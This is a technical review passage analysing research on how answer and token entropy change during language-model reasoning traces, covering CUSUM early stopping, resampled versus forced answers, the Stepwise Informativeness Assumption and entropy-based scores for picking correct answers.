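For every model, the position of the drop in uncertainty, measured as a percentage of the trace, differs by more than 20 points between easy and hard problems. Xu and colleagues also conclude that stronger models settle earlier, but the evidence is weak. The models differ by only about one to four points, and Qwen3-14B, which settled first, was slightly less accurate than the 4-billion-parameter model on the benchmarks in the same paper (73.69% against 74.32%). The percentage also depends on how long the model continues after settling. If a model settles at token 3,000, the drop is at 50% of a 6,000-token trace but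 at 30% of a 10,000-token trace.

The clearest graph of the two phases exaggerates the drop. To average traces of different lengths, Xu and colleagues aligned them at the point where each one's entropy fell most sharply. Any set of declining curves averaged this way will show a sharp fall at that point. For example, if entropy fell by an average of 1 nat over 20 random steps, each drawn from the same exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, the largest step would average 0.18 nats. The aligned average would then have a drop about four times as steep as the slope around it, even though the steps differ only by chance. But alignment alone would leave a slope on both sides of the drop, whereas Xu and colleagues describe plateaus. They also show six single traces with the same pattern.

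In a breakdown of the DeepSeek model's traces on AIME 2025, 63% had at least one reading typical of the first phase after their first low reading. In another 36%, every later reading was typical of the second phase, and the remaining 1% never left the first phase. This test is strict because a trace fails if it has a single stray reading. If each of 50 readings after the drop had a 1% chance of looking uncertain, 39% of traces would fail. The breakdown also conflicts with the paper's main results, which give the same model 41% accuracy on AIME 2025, while the accuracies for the three groups combine to about 62%.

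### Detecting the drop while the model writes

A program that stops the model at the first low reading will sometimes stop it during a brief dip. Xu and colleagues therefore use CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from the 1950s for detecting a change in a stream of measurements.

1. From 100 calibration traces, build two histograms of the readings: f₀ for those before the drop and f₁ for those after it.
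2. For each new reading H_i, compute Z_i = ln(f₁(H_i) / f₀(H_i)). This is positive if the reading is more typical of the second phase and negative if it is more typical of the first.
3. Add it to a running score that can't go below zero: S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + Z_i), starting from S₀ = 0.
4. Stop the model when the score reaches a threshold h, and return the forced answer.

For example, suppose readings are only "high" or "low". Before the drop, 20% are low, and after it, 90% are. A low reading then adds ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.50, to the score, and a high reading subtracts 2.08, but the score can't go below 0. With a threshold of 4, the readings low, high, low, low, low give scores of 1.50, 0, 1.50, 3.01 and 4.51. The high reading cancels the first low one, and the model stops at the fifth reading.

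The threshold h sets the balance between stopping too early and stopping too late. If the readings were independent and no drop ever came, the program would run for at least e^h readings on average before stopping by mistake. After a real drop, the score grows with each reading by an average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, so the delay is about h divided by that divergence. The next table gives the thresholds, the delays they imply, and the results averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

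| Model | Threshold h | Implied delay, tokens | Average full trace, tokens | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, stopped early | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35 | 5,100 | 12,169 | 45.02% | 44.44% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 125 | 12,200 | 17,078 | 74.32% | 73.30% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65 | 8,200 | 12,196 | 73.69% | 71.45% | 11.1% |

The long delays probably explain why the savings are so small. If Qwen3-4B settles 54% of the way through a trace of average length, fewer than 8,000 tokens remain, and the model will usually finish before the score reaches 125. Xu and colleagues chose high thresholds because accuracy kept improving for about 20 readings after the drop, but the delays last 40 to 95 readings.

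The thresholds also suggest that the readings are far from independent. If they were independent, a threshold of 7 would allow one false alarm in about 1,100 readings, or 140,000 tokens, which is much longer than these traces. Runs of low readings before the real drop would require a higher threshold, and the many traces that went back to high entropy fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem that detectors of this kind still work on dependent data, but it covers whether they eventually find a change, not how often they raise false alarms.

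Across the three models, early stopping with CUSUM reduced accuracy from 64.34% to 63.06% and saved 10.1% of the tokens. The paper's abstract gives the saving as 11.1%, but that figure is for Qwen3-14B alone. Two earlier methods used about as many tokens as CUSUM but were less accurate. DEER, which stops at the first sufficiently confident answer, scored 59.78%, and Dynasor, which stops when the forced answers keep repeating, scored 58.70%. More than half of CUSUM's lead over Dynasor comes from Dynasor's score of 19.32% with the DeepSeek model on GPQA-Diamond. Guessing would give 25%, so something other than the timing of the stop may have gone wrong there. CUSUM's lead over DEER is spread more evenly across the results.

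The interruptions add little running time. On AIME 2025, stopping early cut the DeepSeek model's tokens by 19% and its running time by 17%, from 504 to 419 seconds. Stopping early lowered accuracy more when the settings were carried over unchanged to LiveCodeBench questions about what a program will output. Qwen3-4B used 9.6% fewer tokens on these questions, and its score fell from 90.92% to 86.60%.

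Xu and colleagues also used the final score to weight votes when a model answers the same question many times. With 64 traces per question on AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B scored 3.33 points higher than with an ordinary majority vote, a difference of one question out of 30.

### A gradual decline in the averages

An earlier study, *Think or Not?* (2025), found a more gradual change. It cut traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at paragraph breaks and forced an answer at each cut. For multiple-choice questions, it measured uncertainty from the probabilities of the options. For mathematics, it searched for the five most likely complete answers and multiplied the token probabilities in each. This method comes closer to answer entropy than a mean over positions does.

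The researchers then rescaled every trace to run from 0 to 1 and fitted one curve to the questions the model got right and another to those it got wrong. On MMLU-Pro (academic questions) and MuSR (questions about long stories), entropy declined smoothly. On CommonsenseQA, which needs little reasoning, it fell mostly near the start. On ProntoQA, which consists of logic puzzles with two possible answers, entropy rose and then fell. Questions the model later answered correctly tended to have lower entropy before the first reasoning step, perhaps because they were easier.

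The same study stops the model at the first paragraph break where entropy is low enough. It divides the entropy by the number of candidate answers and compares the result with α × 0.531 bits, where 0.531 is the largest value that a single term −p log₂ p can take. With five candidates and α = 0.1, the limit on the total entropy is 0.265 bits, or 0.184 nats. A model just meets this limit if it gives one answer a probability of 95.5% and another the remaining 4.5%.

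This simple rule saved far more tokens than CUSUM did. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's average trace shrank from 14,596 to 4,634 tokens, while accuracy rose from 70.67% to 71.33%, or from 106 to 107 correct answers in 150 attempts. Across six benchmarks, token use fell by about half, with accuracy the same or slightly higher. Looser limits reduced accuracy on some tasks, from 99.96% to as low as 71.60% on ProntoQA and from 77.14% to 60.00% on MMLU-Pro.

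It isn't clear why stopping at a single low reading worked so well here. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DEER also acted on a single reading, and it lowered the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2025 by almost five points. The 32-billion-parameter models may have fewer misleading dips, or entropy over complete answers may be a steadier signal than a mean over token positions. Nobody seems to have run both rules on the same traces.

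### Abrupt drops can average to a smooth curve

The two findings are compatible if the drop comes at different points in different traces. Suppose every trace has an entropy of a before its drop and b after it. The average at position s is then

b + (a − b) × (share of traces that haven't dropped by s)

If each trace's uncertainty about the answer drops abruptly from 1 nat to 0.1 nats, and the drops are spread evenly between 20% and 80% of the way through the trace, the average falls in a straight line between those points. It is 0.775 nats at 35%, 0.55 at the midpoint and 0.325 at 65%, though no single trace has any of these values. Traces that all decline gradually could produce the same line, so a smooth average doesn't show whether single traces change gradually or abruptly.

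The point at which a model commits to an answer varies a great deal from trace to trace. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) measured this by sampling 16 continuations from every 16th token. They ran 16 open models on four sets of questions, mostly grade-school mathematics, algebra and science. They define the commitment time as the first point after which one answer always keeps at least 80% of the continuations. As a share of the trace, the commitment time had a standard deviation of 0.322 among traces by the same model on the same set of questions. Differences between models contributed 0.160 and differences between question sets 0.065. Some of this spread is noise, because an answer with a true probability of 85% will get fewer than 13 of the 16 continuations about one time in five, and the commitment then seems later than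 it was. The traces were at most 600 tokens long, so the figures may not apply to reasoning models that write thousands.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also measure how evenly the movement is spread over a trace. If J_k is the total variation distance between the answer distributions at one checkpoint and the next, and there are K such steps, the measure is

PR = (Σ J_k)² / (K Σ J_k²)

The measure equals 1 if the distribution moves by the same amount at every step and 1/K if it moves at only one of the K steps. In principle, it could show whether single traces change gradually or abruptly, but 16 continuations are too few for that. Suppose two answers are equally likely for the first half of 20 steps, and then one jumps to certainty. The true value is 0.05, but sampling noise adds an apparent movement of about 0.14 to each step before the jump. This raises the measured value to roughly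 0.3 and makes an abrupt change look much more gradual.

A fairer test would locate the sharpest drop with one set of continuations and measure its size with another, because a drop caused by noise wouldn't show up in the second set. The work of Bigelow, Zur and colleagues comes closest to this. They found sharp changes on only a minority of questions, but their curves come from resampling, while the two-phase curves come from forced answers.

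### What an entropy curve leaves out

An entropy curve can stay flat while the most probable answer changes. If the answers 12 and 15 have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at one checkpoint and 0.1 and 0.9 at the next, the entropy is 0.325 nats both times. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues looked for such cases by pairing traces that different models wrote for the same question. Two traces with similar entropy curves could differ in which answer was most probable and whether that answer was correct. In one of their examples, the answer 12 leads at first, then its probability shifts to 18.

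The full distributions also give some support to the idea that more capable models settle on an answer earlier. Models trained to follow instructions committed earlier than their base models, switched less often between leading answers, and were more accurate. Larger models tended to do the same, but less consistently. Raising the sampling temperature made models commit later.

### Why resampled answer entropy falls on average

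When researchers measure answer entropy by resampling, part of the decline is a mathematical necessity. Let c be the question and everything written so far, X the next token the model will draw, and A the answer it will reach if it carries on. The chain rule gives

H(A | c) − Σ_x p(x) H(A | c, x) = I(X; A | c) ≥ 0

The sum on the left is the answer entropy after the next token, averaged over the tokens the model might draw. It can't exceed the answer entropy before the token, because mutual information is never negative. The two are equal only if the token carries no information about the answer.

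The same holds at every prefix, so it holds on average over all prefixes of a given length. If h_t is the average answer entropy after t tokens, then

h₀ ≥ h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ …

Once the model has written its answer, no uncertainty about it is left, so on average the answer entropy falls by a total of exactly h₀, its starting value.

This derivation assumes nothing about which answer is correct or how good the reasoning is. If a model writes ten paragraphs about the weather and then answers 12 or 15 with equal probability, its answer entropy falls from 0.693 nats to zero, even if the correct answer is 18. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, expect the same decline in reasoning that people write, and they connect it with the way human language spreads information over a text. But the decline doesn't depend on any property of language, because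 learning more of a text never raises the average uncertainty about how it ends. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also prove that entropy can fall without the correct answer becoming more likely, so a fall is evidence of good reasoning only under further conditions.

The probability of each answer moves towards 0% or 100% in individual traces, but its average across traces doesn't change. This is because the distribution before a token is the average of the distributions after each possible token, weighted by that token's probability. If 60% of continuations from the question reach the correct answer, then on average 60% of continuations from later prefixes do too.

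### Why a single trace can rise

The inequality holds on average, so a single draw can still raise the answer entropy. In the earlier example, a token with probability 0.9 settled the answer as 12, and the alternative left an even choice between 12 and 15. Drawing the alternative raised the entropy from 0.199 to 0.693 nats. Ville's inequality limits how likely such rises are. If a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches a level L is at most its starting value divided by L. A trace that starts at 0.199 nats therefore has at most a 29% chance of ever reaching 0.693 nats, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 2 nats.

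Even an average can rise if a researcher groups or aligns traces by something that happens later. Suppose that in the example the decisive token is the 100th, that traces which settle on 12 end at token 200, and that the others stay undecided until they end at token 1,000. After 100 tokens, the average entropy has fallen from 0.199 to 0.069 nats. But if the researcher measures each trace 30% of the way through, the short traces are at token 60, where their entropy is still 0.199, and the long ones are at token 300, where it is 0.693. The average is 0.248, higher than at the start. Grouping traces by their final answer has a similar effect. Every trace that ends in 15 passed through the unlikely token, so entropy rises in all of them before it falls.

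The trace also has to be a random sample, drawn with the same settings as the continuations. Forking Paths Analysis usually follows the most likely token at every position, so the answer entropy along its base path can rise.

### Why the guarantee fails for forced answers

The derivation doesn't hold when a prompt forces the answer, because the forced distribution before a token is no longer the weighted average of those after it. Forced answers can be much less accurate than resampled ones. *Think or Not?* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 22.67% of AIME 2025 questions right when told to answer without thinking first, although it still wrote about 2,300 tokens per answer. With its usual reasoning, it got 56.67% right. Resampling from the question would give 56.67% even before the first word of reasoning, because every continuation includes the reasoning still to come.

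Forced answer entropy can therefore rise even when the model has no choices to make. In the earlier problem about the binary digits of 66666, the obvious answer is 20 and the correct one is 19. A model forced to answer at once might give 95% to 20 and 5% to 19, an entropy of 0.199 nats. If it always notices the mistake later, a forced answer at that moment might be evenly split, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. The resampled entropy would be zero throughout, since the model always ends at 19. *Think or Not?* suggests a similar explanation for the early rise on ProntoQA, where the first steps may make an overconfident model consider the other answer.

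When a model always gets a long calculation right, the resampled entropy is zero throughout, but the forced entropy may still drop abruptly when the model writes the last intermediate result. The drop in Xu and colleagues' two-phase result could therefore occur when the model chooses between competing answers, or when it finishes a calculation whose result was never in doubt. Resampling just before and just after the drop would show which of these happened.

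## When falling entropy goes with a correct answer

Resampled answer entropy falls on average whether or not the answer is right. Yet many methods select or stop reasoning traces because their entropy is falling, often successfully. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, by Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, states a condition under which falling entropy should accompany progress towards the correct answer. A small example from the paper shows why a condition like this is needed.

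### Two answers and one token

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. It then samples one of two equally likely tokens. The correct answer has a probability of 0.9 after one token and 0.1 after the other. Either way, the answer entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats.

Entropy falls after either token, but the log-probability of the correct answer falls on average too. It changes by ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 after one token and by ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 after the other, for an average of −0.511.

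Its average probability is still 0.5. The loss appears only in log-probability, where a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 is a larger change than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Jensen's inequality implies that the average change in log-probability cannot be positive when the traces are random samples and the probabilities come from resampling. A negative average is therefore normal even for a model that reasons well. The example is unusual because entropy falls after both tokens, so the whole loss coincides with falling entropy.

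The token carries 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of information about the answer the model will give, but it doesn't show whether that answer is right. The question determines the correct answer, so given the question, the mutual information between the trace and the correct answer is zero. When researchers speak of information about the correct answer, they usually mean an increase in the probability some model assigns to it.

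### The assumption

Let H_k be the answer entropy after step k of a trace, and p*_k the probability of the correct answer at that point. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define the fall in entropy and the gain for the correct answer as

δ_k = H_{k−1} − H_k

Δ_k = ln(p*_k / p*_{k−1})

The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption is that, for every step number k at which entropy sometimes falls,

E[Δ_k | δ_k > 0] ≥ ε_k > 0

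The assumption is that, averaged over questions and the traces the model writes, the correct answer gains log-probability in steps that lower the answer entropy. It may still lose log-probability in some of these steps. The assumption doesn't restrict steps where entropy stays level or rises. But the average change over all steps can't be positive, so if the assumption holds, the correct answer must lose log-probability on average in those other steps.

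In an earlier example, a token with probability 0.9 settles the answer as 12, and a token with probability 0.1 leaves an even choice between 12 and 15, so the probability of 12 starts at 0.95. If 12 is correct, the assumption holds at this step, because the likely token lowers the entropy and adds 0.051 to the log-probability of 12, while the unlikely token raises the entropy and subtracts 0.642. If 15 is correct, the assumption fails, because the likely token lowers the entropy just as much but reduces the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to zero.

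With two possible answers, entropy depends only on how far the leading answer's probability is above 0.5. When entropy falls further, the leading answer has usually become more probable, which raises the correct answer's probability if it is ahead and lowers it if it is behind. In such cases, assuming that falling entropy goes with a correct answer is close to assuming that the model usually gives the correct answer the higher probability.

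The logarithm also makes the assumption sensitive to confident mistakes. From a starting probability of 0.5, the correct answer's log probability rises by 0.693 if the answer becomes certain but falls by 13.1 if its probability drops to one in a million, so one such failure cancels about 19 complete successes. Small samples can't measure losses this large, because if the correct answer doesn't appear in 16 continuations, its estimated probability is zero, which has no finite logarithm.

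### What training is supposed to contribute

Maximum-likelihood training teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text, which moves the model's distribution towards that of the text. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that if partial reasoning in the training text carries information about the answer that follows, a model whose distribution is close enough to the text's will also write reasoning that carries information about its own answers. The theorem holds whether the answers in the text are right or wrong.

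They argue that the link between falling entropy and correctness comes from later training. Supervised fine-tuning uses worked solutions that end in correct answers, so the model learns steps that make a correct answer more predictable. Reinforcement learning then strengthens traces that reach correct answers. On this account, a base model need not satisfy the assumption, because it has only learned to continue text, and even a well-trained model may violate it on problems that are too hard for it. The researchers don't derive the assumption from any training objective, so this part of the argument depends on experiments.

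### Tests on sixteen models

Testing the assumption directly would require estimating the average gain at every step, which takes too much computation. The researchers instead calculated the correlation along each trace between the answer entropy and −ln p*, the surprisal of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the two tend to rise and fall together.

They ran 16 open models on GSM8K, SVAMP (arithmetic word problems), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and the algebra problems in MATH. They estimated the probabilities by resampling. The table gives the average correlation for the six models they tested both as base models and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

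| Model, base → instruction-tuned | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | MATH algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 → 0.52 | 0.17 → 0.46 | −0.21 → 0.58 | −0.56 → 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 → 0.58 | 0.42 → 0.40 | −0.37 → 0.55 | −0.20 → 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.84 | 0.34 → 0.67 | −0.10 → 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 → 0.76 | 0.34 → 0.77 | −0.03 → 0.71 | −0.39 → 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.47 | −0.10 → 0.79 | −0.62 → 0.51 |
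| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 → 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.93 | 0.70 → 0.85 | 0.29 → 0.73 |

The correlation rose in 23 of the 24 comparisons, which fits the claim that training after the base stage strengthens the link. But both Qwen base models already had strong correlations on GSM8K, so instruction tuning isn't always necessary for a strong link. The only model tested that was optimized for reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, didn't have the highest correlation on any of the four datasets, although the paper states that such models show the strongest link.

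On MATH, that model's correlation was −0.77, the lowest in the study. The limit of 600 tokens per response is a more likely cause than problems that exceed the model's abilities, which is how the researchers explain low values on MATH. In experiments by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen solved 92.8% of MATH-500. A reasoning model often needs more than 600 tokens, and the researchers count every response without a readable answer as the same "null" answer. If nearly all continuations reach the limit before giving an answer, the measured entropy is close to zero. It then rises as some continuations begin to reach the correct answer, so the correlation is negative even though the model is making progress.

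The correlation probably also depends on accuracy. With two possible answers, it is positive when the correct one is more probable and negative when it is less probable. Instruction-tuned models tend to be right more often than base models, and larger models more often than smaller ones, so the correlation could be higher for them even if training only produced more correct answers. Comparing models on questions where they are equally accurate would show whether training has any other effect.

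A fine-tuning experiment has the same weakness. The researchers trained the base version of Gemma-2-2B on worked GSM8K solutions for three passes through the data, and the correlation went from negative to positive. They conclude that supervision causes the link. But the training can also teach the model to solve more problems and to write answers in a format the evaluation can parse. Training a second copy on solutions that have the same format but wrong answers would help separate these effects.

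Their test with shuffled text is easier to interpret. On 100 GSM8K questions, they shuffled the tokens of each prefix before resampling. The correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.02 for the distilled DeepSeek model and from 0.74 to −0.01 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, so longer prefixes alone don't explain it.

### Measuring progress towards a known answer

If the correct answer is known, researchers can measure how much each step helps a model predict it. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, use the information gain of each step to find where reasoning fails, without needing people to label the steps. In its general form, the gain of step j is

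G_j = E[ln p(Y | X_j)] − E[ln p(Y | X_{j−1})]

Here Y is the correct answer, X_j is the question plus the first j steps, p is the probability from a model that predicts the answer, and the averages are over many problems. If a step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6 on every problem, its gain is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If the probability stays at 0.2, the gain is zero, and the step may be wrong or may add nothing useful.

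The gain depends on which model predicts the answer. A perfect predictor could predict the answer from the question alone, so no step would have any gain. With a weaker predictor, a multiplication may have a large gain even though its result was never in doubt, as happens with forced answers. Ton and colleagues tested their framework on toy arithmetic, GSM8K and PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions. They report that it located failures more accurately than methods that use only the outcome.

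Guo also uses the known answer, averaging Qwen3-8B's token entropy over the answer's tokens after each step. The study uses 4,986 MATH problems in seven subjects, and Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy ranged from 63% to 95% across those subjects. Guo stretched or compressed the entropy curves to a common number of steps and averaged them separately for correct and incorrect solutions.

Entropy fell during correct solutions in every subject. During incorrect solutions, it typically stayed flat or rose in subjects with low accuracy. In subjects with high accuracy, it sometimes fell but stayed higher than in correct solutions. Incorrect solutions were also longer. In solutions written by people, entropy fell sharply in the first steps and then levelled off, while in the models' correct solutions it fell more evenly.

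These are averages without significance tests, and they don't show how well a single curve predicts whether an answer is correct. The groups also contain different problems. A model fails more often on hard problems, where a partial solution may leave more uncertainty whether or not it contains a mistake.

Guo's own check makes it harder to interpret the curves as information about the correct answer. When he replaced the entropy with the average surprisal of the correct answer's tokens, the curves tended to level off and didn't consistently separate correct from incorrect solutions. The surprisal was often lower for incorrect solutions, meaning the model gave the correct answer's tokens a higher probability after faulty reasoning. This may again be due to the mix of problems. If harder problems have longer answers with many predictable formatting tokens, their average surprisal will be low.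 Comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem would remove this difference.

### Whether entropy falls at every step

Guo suggests discarding solutions whose entropy doesn't decrease and ranking the others by how steeply it falls. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured answer entropy by resampling and found that solutions were more likely to be correct if entropy never rose, but that the size of the fall had no predictive value.

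Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one solution to each of 300 GSM8K problems. After every step, Zhao sampled five continuations of up to 150 tokens and calculated the entropy of their answers. A solution counts as monotone if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

Of the 221 monotone solutions, 152 (68.8%) were correct, compared with 37 of the other 79 (46.8%), an odds ratio of 2.5. The total fall in entropy was barely correlated with correctness (rank correlation −0.06), and its average was slightly larger for incorrect solutions (0.68 nats) than for correct ones (0.59 nats).

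The table includes Zhao's other runs. The odds ratios in the last two rows follow from the reported accuracies.

| Model and problems | Solutions | Share monotone | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, others | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K sample | 300 | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, GSM8K sample | 300 | 39.7% | 72.3% | 37.6% | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full GSM8K test | 1,319 | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% | 3.1 |
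| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% | 4.0 |

The gap is in the same direction every time, though three more runs with 300 GSM8K problems and different random seeds gave smaller gaps of 5 to 14 percentage points. Accuracy also fell as the number of rises in entropy increased. On MATH-500, it was 63.7% with no rises, 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. The same Qwen model solved 63% of the first sample but about 90% of the full test, so something besides the choice of problems must have differed between the runs.

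Zhao describes monotone solutions as ones in which entropy decreases at every step, but the definition also allows entropy to stay constant. If all five continuations give the same answer after every step, the entropy is zero throughout and the solution counts as monotone. Such a solution may well be correct even though its entropy never falls, which helps explain why the total fall in entropy does not predict correctness.

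With so few continuations, the test partly measures how certain the model is. If an answer's probability stays at 0.99 over five successive readings, the curve will be monotone about 82% of the time despite sampling noise. If the probability stays at 0.95, the curve will be monotone only about 39% of the time, although the true entropy never rises in either case. Zhao found that the test predicted correctness better than either the entropy at the last step or agreement at the first. Comparing the test with the average answer entropy over all steps would show whether the shape of the curve matters apart from its height.

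Zhao also reports that the result is the same for any tolerance from 0 to 0.10 nats. But five answers can produce only seven different entropies, and neighbouring values are more than 0.10 apart, so a tolerance in this range can hardly change anything. The check on difficulty is more useful, though it covers only the first 300 problems. The odds ratio remained 2.4 after Zhao controlled for question length, solution length, and how often three separate responses agreed.

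The 150-token limit may also distort the early readings. Full solutions in the first run averaged 235 tokens and about five steps, so many continuations from the first step probably stopped before reaching an answer. The program takes a number from the end of each continuation, which in those cases could be an intermediate result. Solutions to MATH problems are usually longer, so the effect may be greater there.

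For deciding which answers to trust, Zhao's method beat the simple signals in the comparison but did not beat voting. If the model answers only the 73.7% of problems with monotone solutions, its accuracy is 68.8%. Choosing the same number of problems by the entropy at the last step gives 65.2%, and choosing those with the shortest solutions gives 65.6%. Choosing the problems on which three separate responses agree most gives 70.6% and uses 831 tokens per problem, compared with an estimated 1,500 for Zhao's method.

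### Counting spikes in token entropy

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, use token entropy, which requires no extra continuations, to test whether incorrect responses have a less stable entropy curve. They count two kinds of event:

- a burst, where H_{t+w} − H_t exceeds a threshold τ_b, so that entropy is much higher than it was w tokens earlier;
- a rebound, where H_t exceeds the lowest entropy so far by more than a threshold τ_r.

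The Entropy Dynamics Instability Score combines these counts with the variance of the token entropy:

EDIS = ½ (bursts + rebounds) × (1 + Var(H))

The researchers scored 26,356 responses by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to problems from GSM8K, MATH, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect response, the correct one has the lower EDIS 80.4% of the time. Mean token entropy ranks such a pair correctly 67.3% of the time.

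The formulas can count a rebound without lost confidence and a burst without growing confusion, although Zhu and colleagues describe them in those terms. About half of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's traces had an entropy below 0.01 nats. If other models are similar, the lowest entropy so far will be close to zero after a few tokens, and from then on every token with an entropy above τ_r counts as a rebound. A single high-entropy token can also count as a burst, because the formula compares only the two ends of the window. EDIS is therefore close to a count of high-entropy tokens.

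That count grows with response length. If 10% of tokens have high entropy, a 500-token response has 50 of them and a 1,000-token response has 100, though both are equally stable. Guo found that incorrect responses tend to be longer, which helps the count predict errors but doesn't help mean entropy, because mean entropy is divided by length. A fair comparison would include response length and the plain number of high-entropy tokens as baselines, but the paper has neither. Its ranking test also pools easy and hard benchmarks, so EDIS gets some credit if it merely gives AIME responses higher scores than GSM8K responses.

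Choosing among answers to the same question avoids the pooling problem. The researchers took a weighted vote among the responses, giving more weight to those with lower EDIS. With the largest number of responses, this was 60.6% accurate on 270 questions, averaged over the three temperatures. Weighting by mean entropy gave 50.9%, weighting by self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, gave 51.7%, and an ordinary majority vote gave 46.2%. On AMC, EDIS did worse than all three.

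The gain may be so large because the model was weak to begin with. Only 24% of its responses to GSM8K at a temperature of 1.0 were correct, and one incorrect response shown in the paper contains stray word fragments and Thai characters. A score that counts high-entropy tokens will easily catch garbled text like this, but catching a mistake in otherwise fluent reasoning is a different problem. Filtering responses with EDIS raised the average accuracy of the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct by only 3.4 points, from 58.8% to 62.2%, compared with 24.6 points for the small model.

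Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, seem to find the opposite pattern. They report that correct traces have more frequent and larger drops in token entropy than incorrect ones. But over a whole trace, the drops and rises must satisfy

sum of drops − sum of rises = H_1 − H_T

where H_1 and H_T are the entropies at the first and last tokens. Over thousands of tokens, this difference is tiny compared with either sum, so a trace with larger total drops also has larger total rises. By this measure, correct traces would be less stable, while EDIS links instability to errors.

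The evidence from Jiang, Wang and colleagues doesn't settle the conflict. In their graphs for AIME 2024, smoothed average token entropy declines more clearly in correct traces, but a decline over thousands of tokens doesn't imply larger drops between neighbouring tokens. They also trained models with a bonus for drops in entropy, divided by the logarithm of the trace's length. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they report that this bonus, followed by a second phase that rewarded short responses, raised accuracy by 8.7% and cut length by 20%. Only correct responses received the bonus, so these gains don't show that drops in entropy can identify a correct response.

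### Smooth steps and an uneven trace

Gwak and colleagues study how token entropy changes between whole steps instead of between single tokens. They start from the uniform information density hypothesis in linguistics, which holds that speakers spread information evenly so that listeners can follow. They ask whether good reasoning is even in the same way.

They rescale the step averages in each trace to run from 0 to 1 and calculate two measures. Global unevenness is the variance of these values over the whole trace. Local unevenness is the number of step-to-step changes more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change. Correct traces on AIME 2025 tended to start with fluctuating entropy and end near zero, which gives a high variance with few sudden changes. Incorrect traces stayed flatter overall but had occasional spikes.

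To test the measures, the researchers sampled five traces per question from each of three reasoning models on four mathematics benchmarks, and repeated this with three random seeds. They then picked one trace per question. Picking the locally smoothest trace was more accurate than picking the least smooth one in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and equal in the other two. The result was much weaker for the whole trace, where picking the most uneven one was better than picking the most even one in only seven of the 12.

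With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, a random trace was correct 40% of the time and the locally smoothest one 53%. Picking by self-certainty, high confidence or low mean entropy each gave 48%. The test has 30 questions, so the lead over these three baselines is only one or two questions. With Qwen3-8B, self-certainty did slightly better than local smoothness on two of the four benchmarks. On three sets of science and law-school admission questions, picking the locally smoothest trace also beat picking the least smooth one, for both models tested.

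The count of sudden changes isn't divided by the number of steps, so shorter traces have fewer chances to score badly. A trace with 11 steps or fewer always gets a perfect score, because it has at most ten changes, and none of them can be more than three standard deviations from their mean. The main comparison doesn't include a baseline that picks the shortest of the five traces, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from length.

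## What hidden states show that token entropy does not

Token entropy reduces each position in a trace to a single number. The hidden state at that position has thousands of coordinates and can contain intermediate results or an answer the model hasn't written yet. Several groups have tried to read this information directly to find out whether a model's answer is fixed before it is apparent in the text.

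Hidden states can make information about the answer easier to extract than it is from the text. They can't add information in the information-theoretic sense, because the model computes them from that text. For example, the question "What is 17 × 23?" determines the answer, but a simple classifier can't get 391 from the words. It may be able to get 391 from a hidden state computed after the model has done the multiplication internally.

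### Mutual-information peaks

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for tokens where the hidden state is especially informative about the correct answer. They ran QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 100 MATH problems and recorded the last-layer hidden state at every token of the trace. They also fed each correct answer to the model by itself, recorded its hidden state, and estimated the mutual information between that state and the hidden state at each token of the trace.

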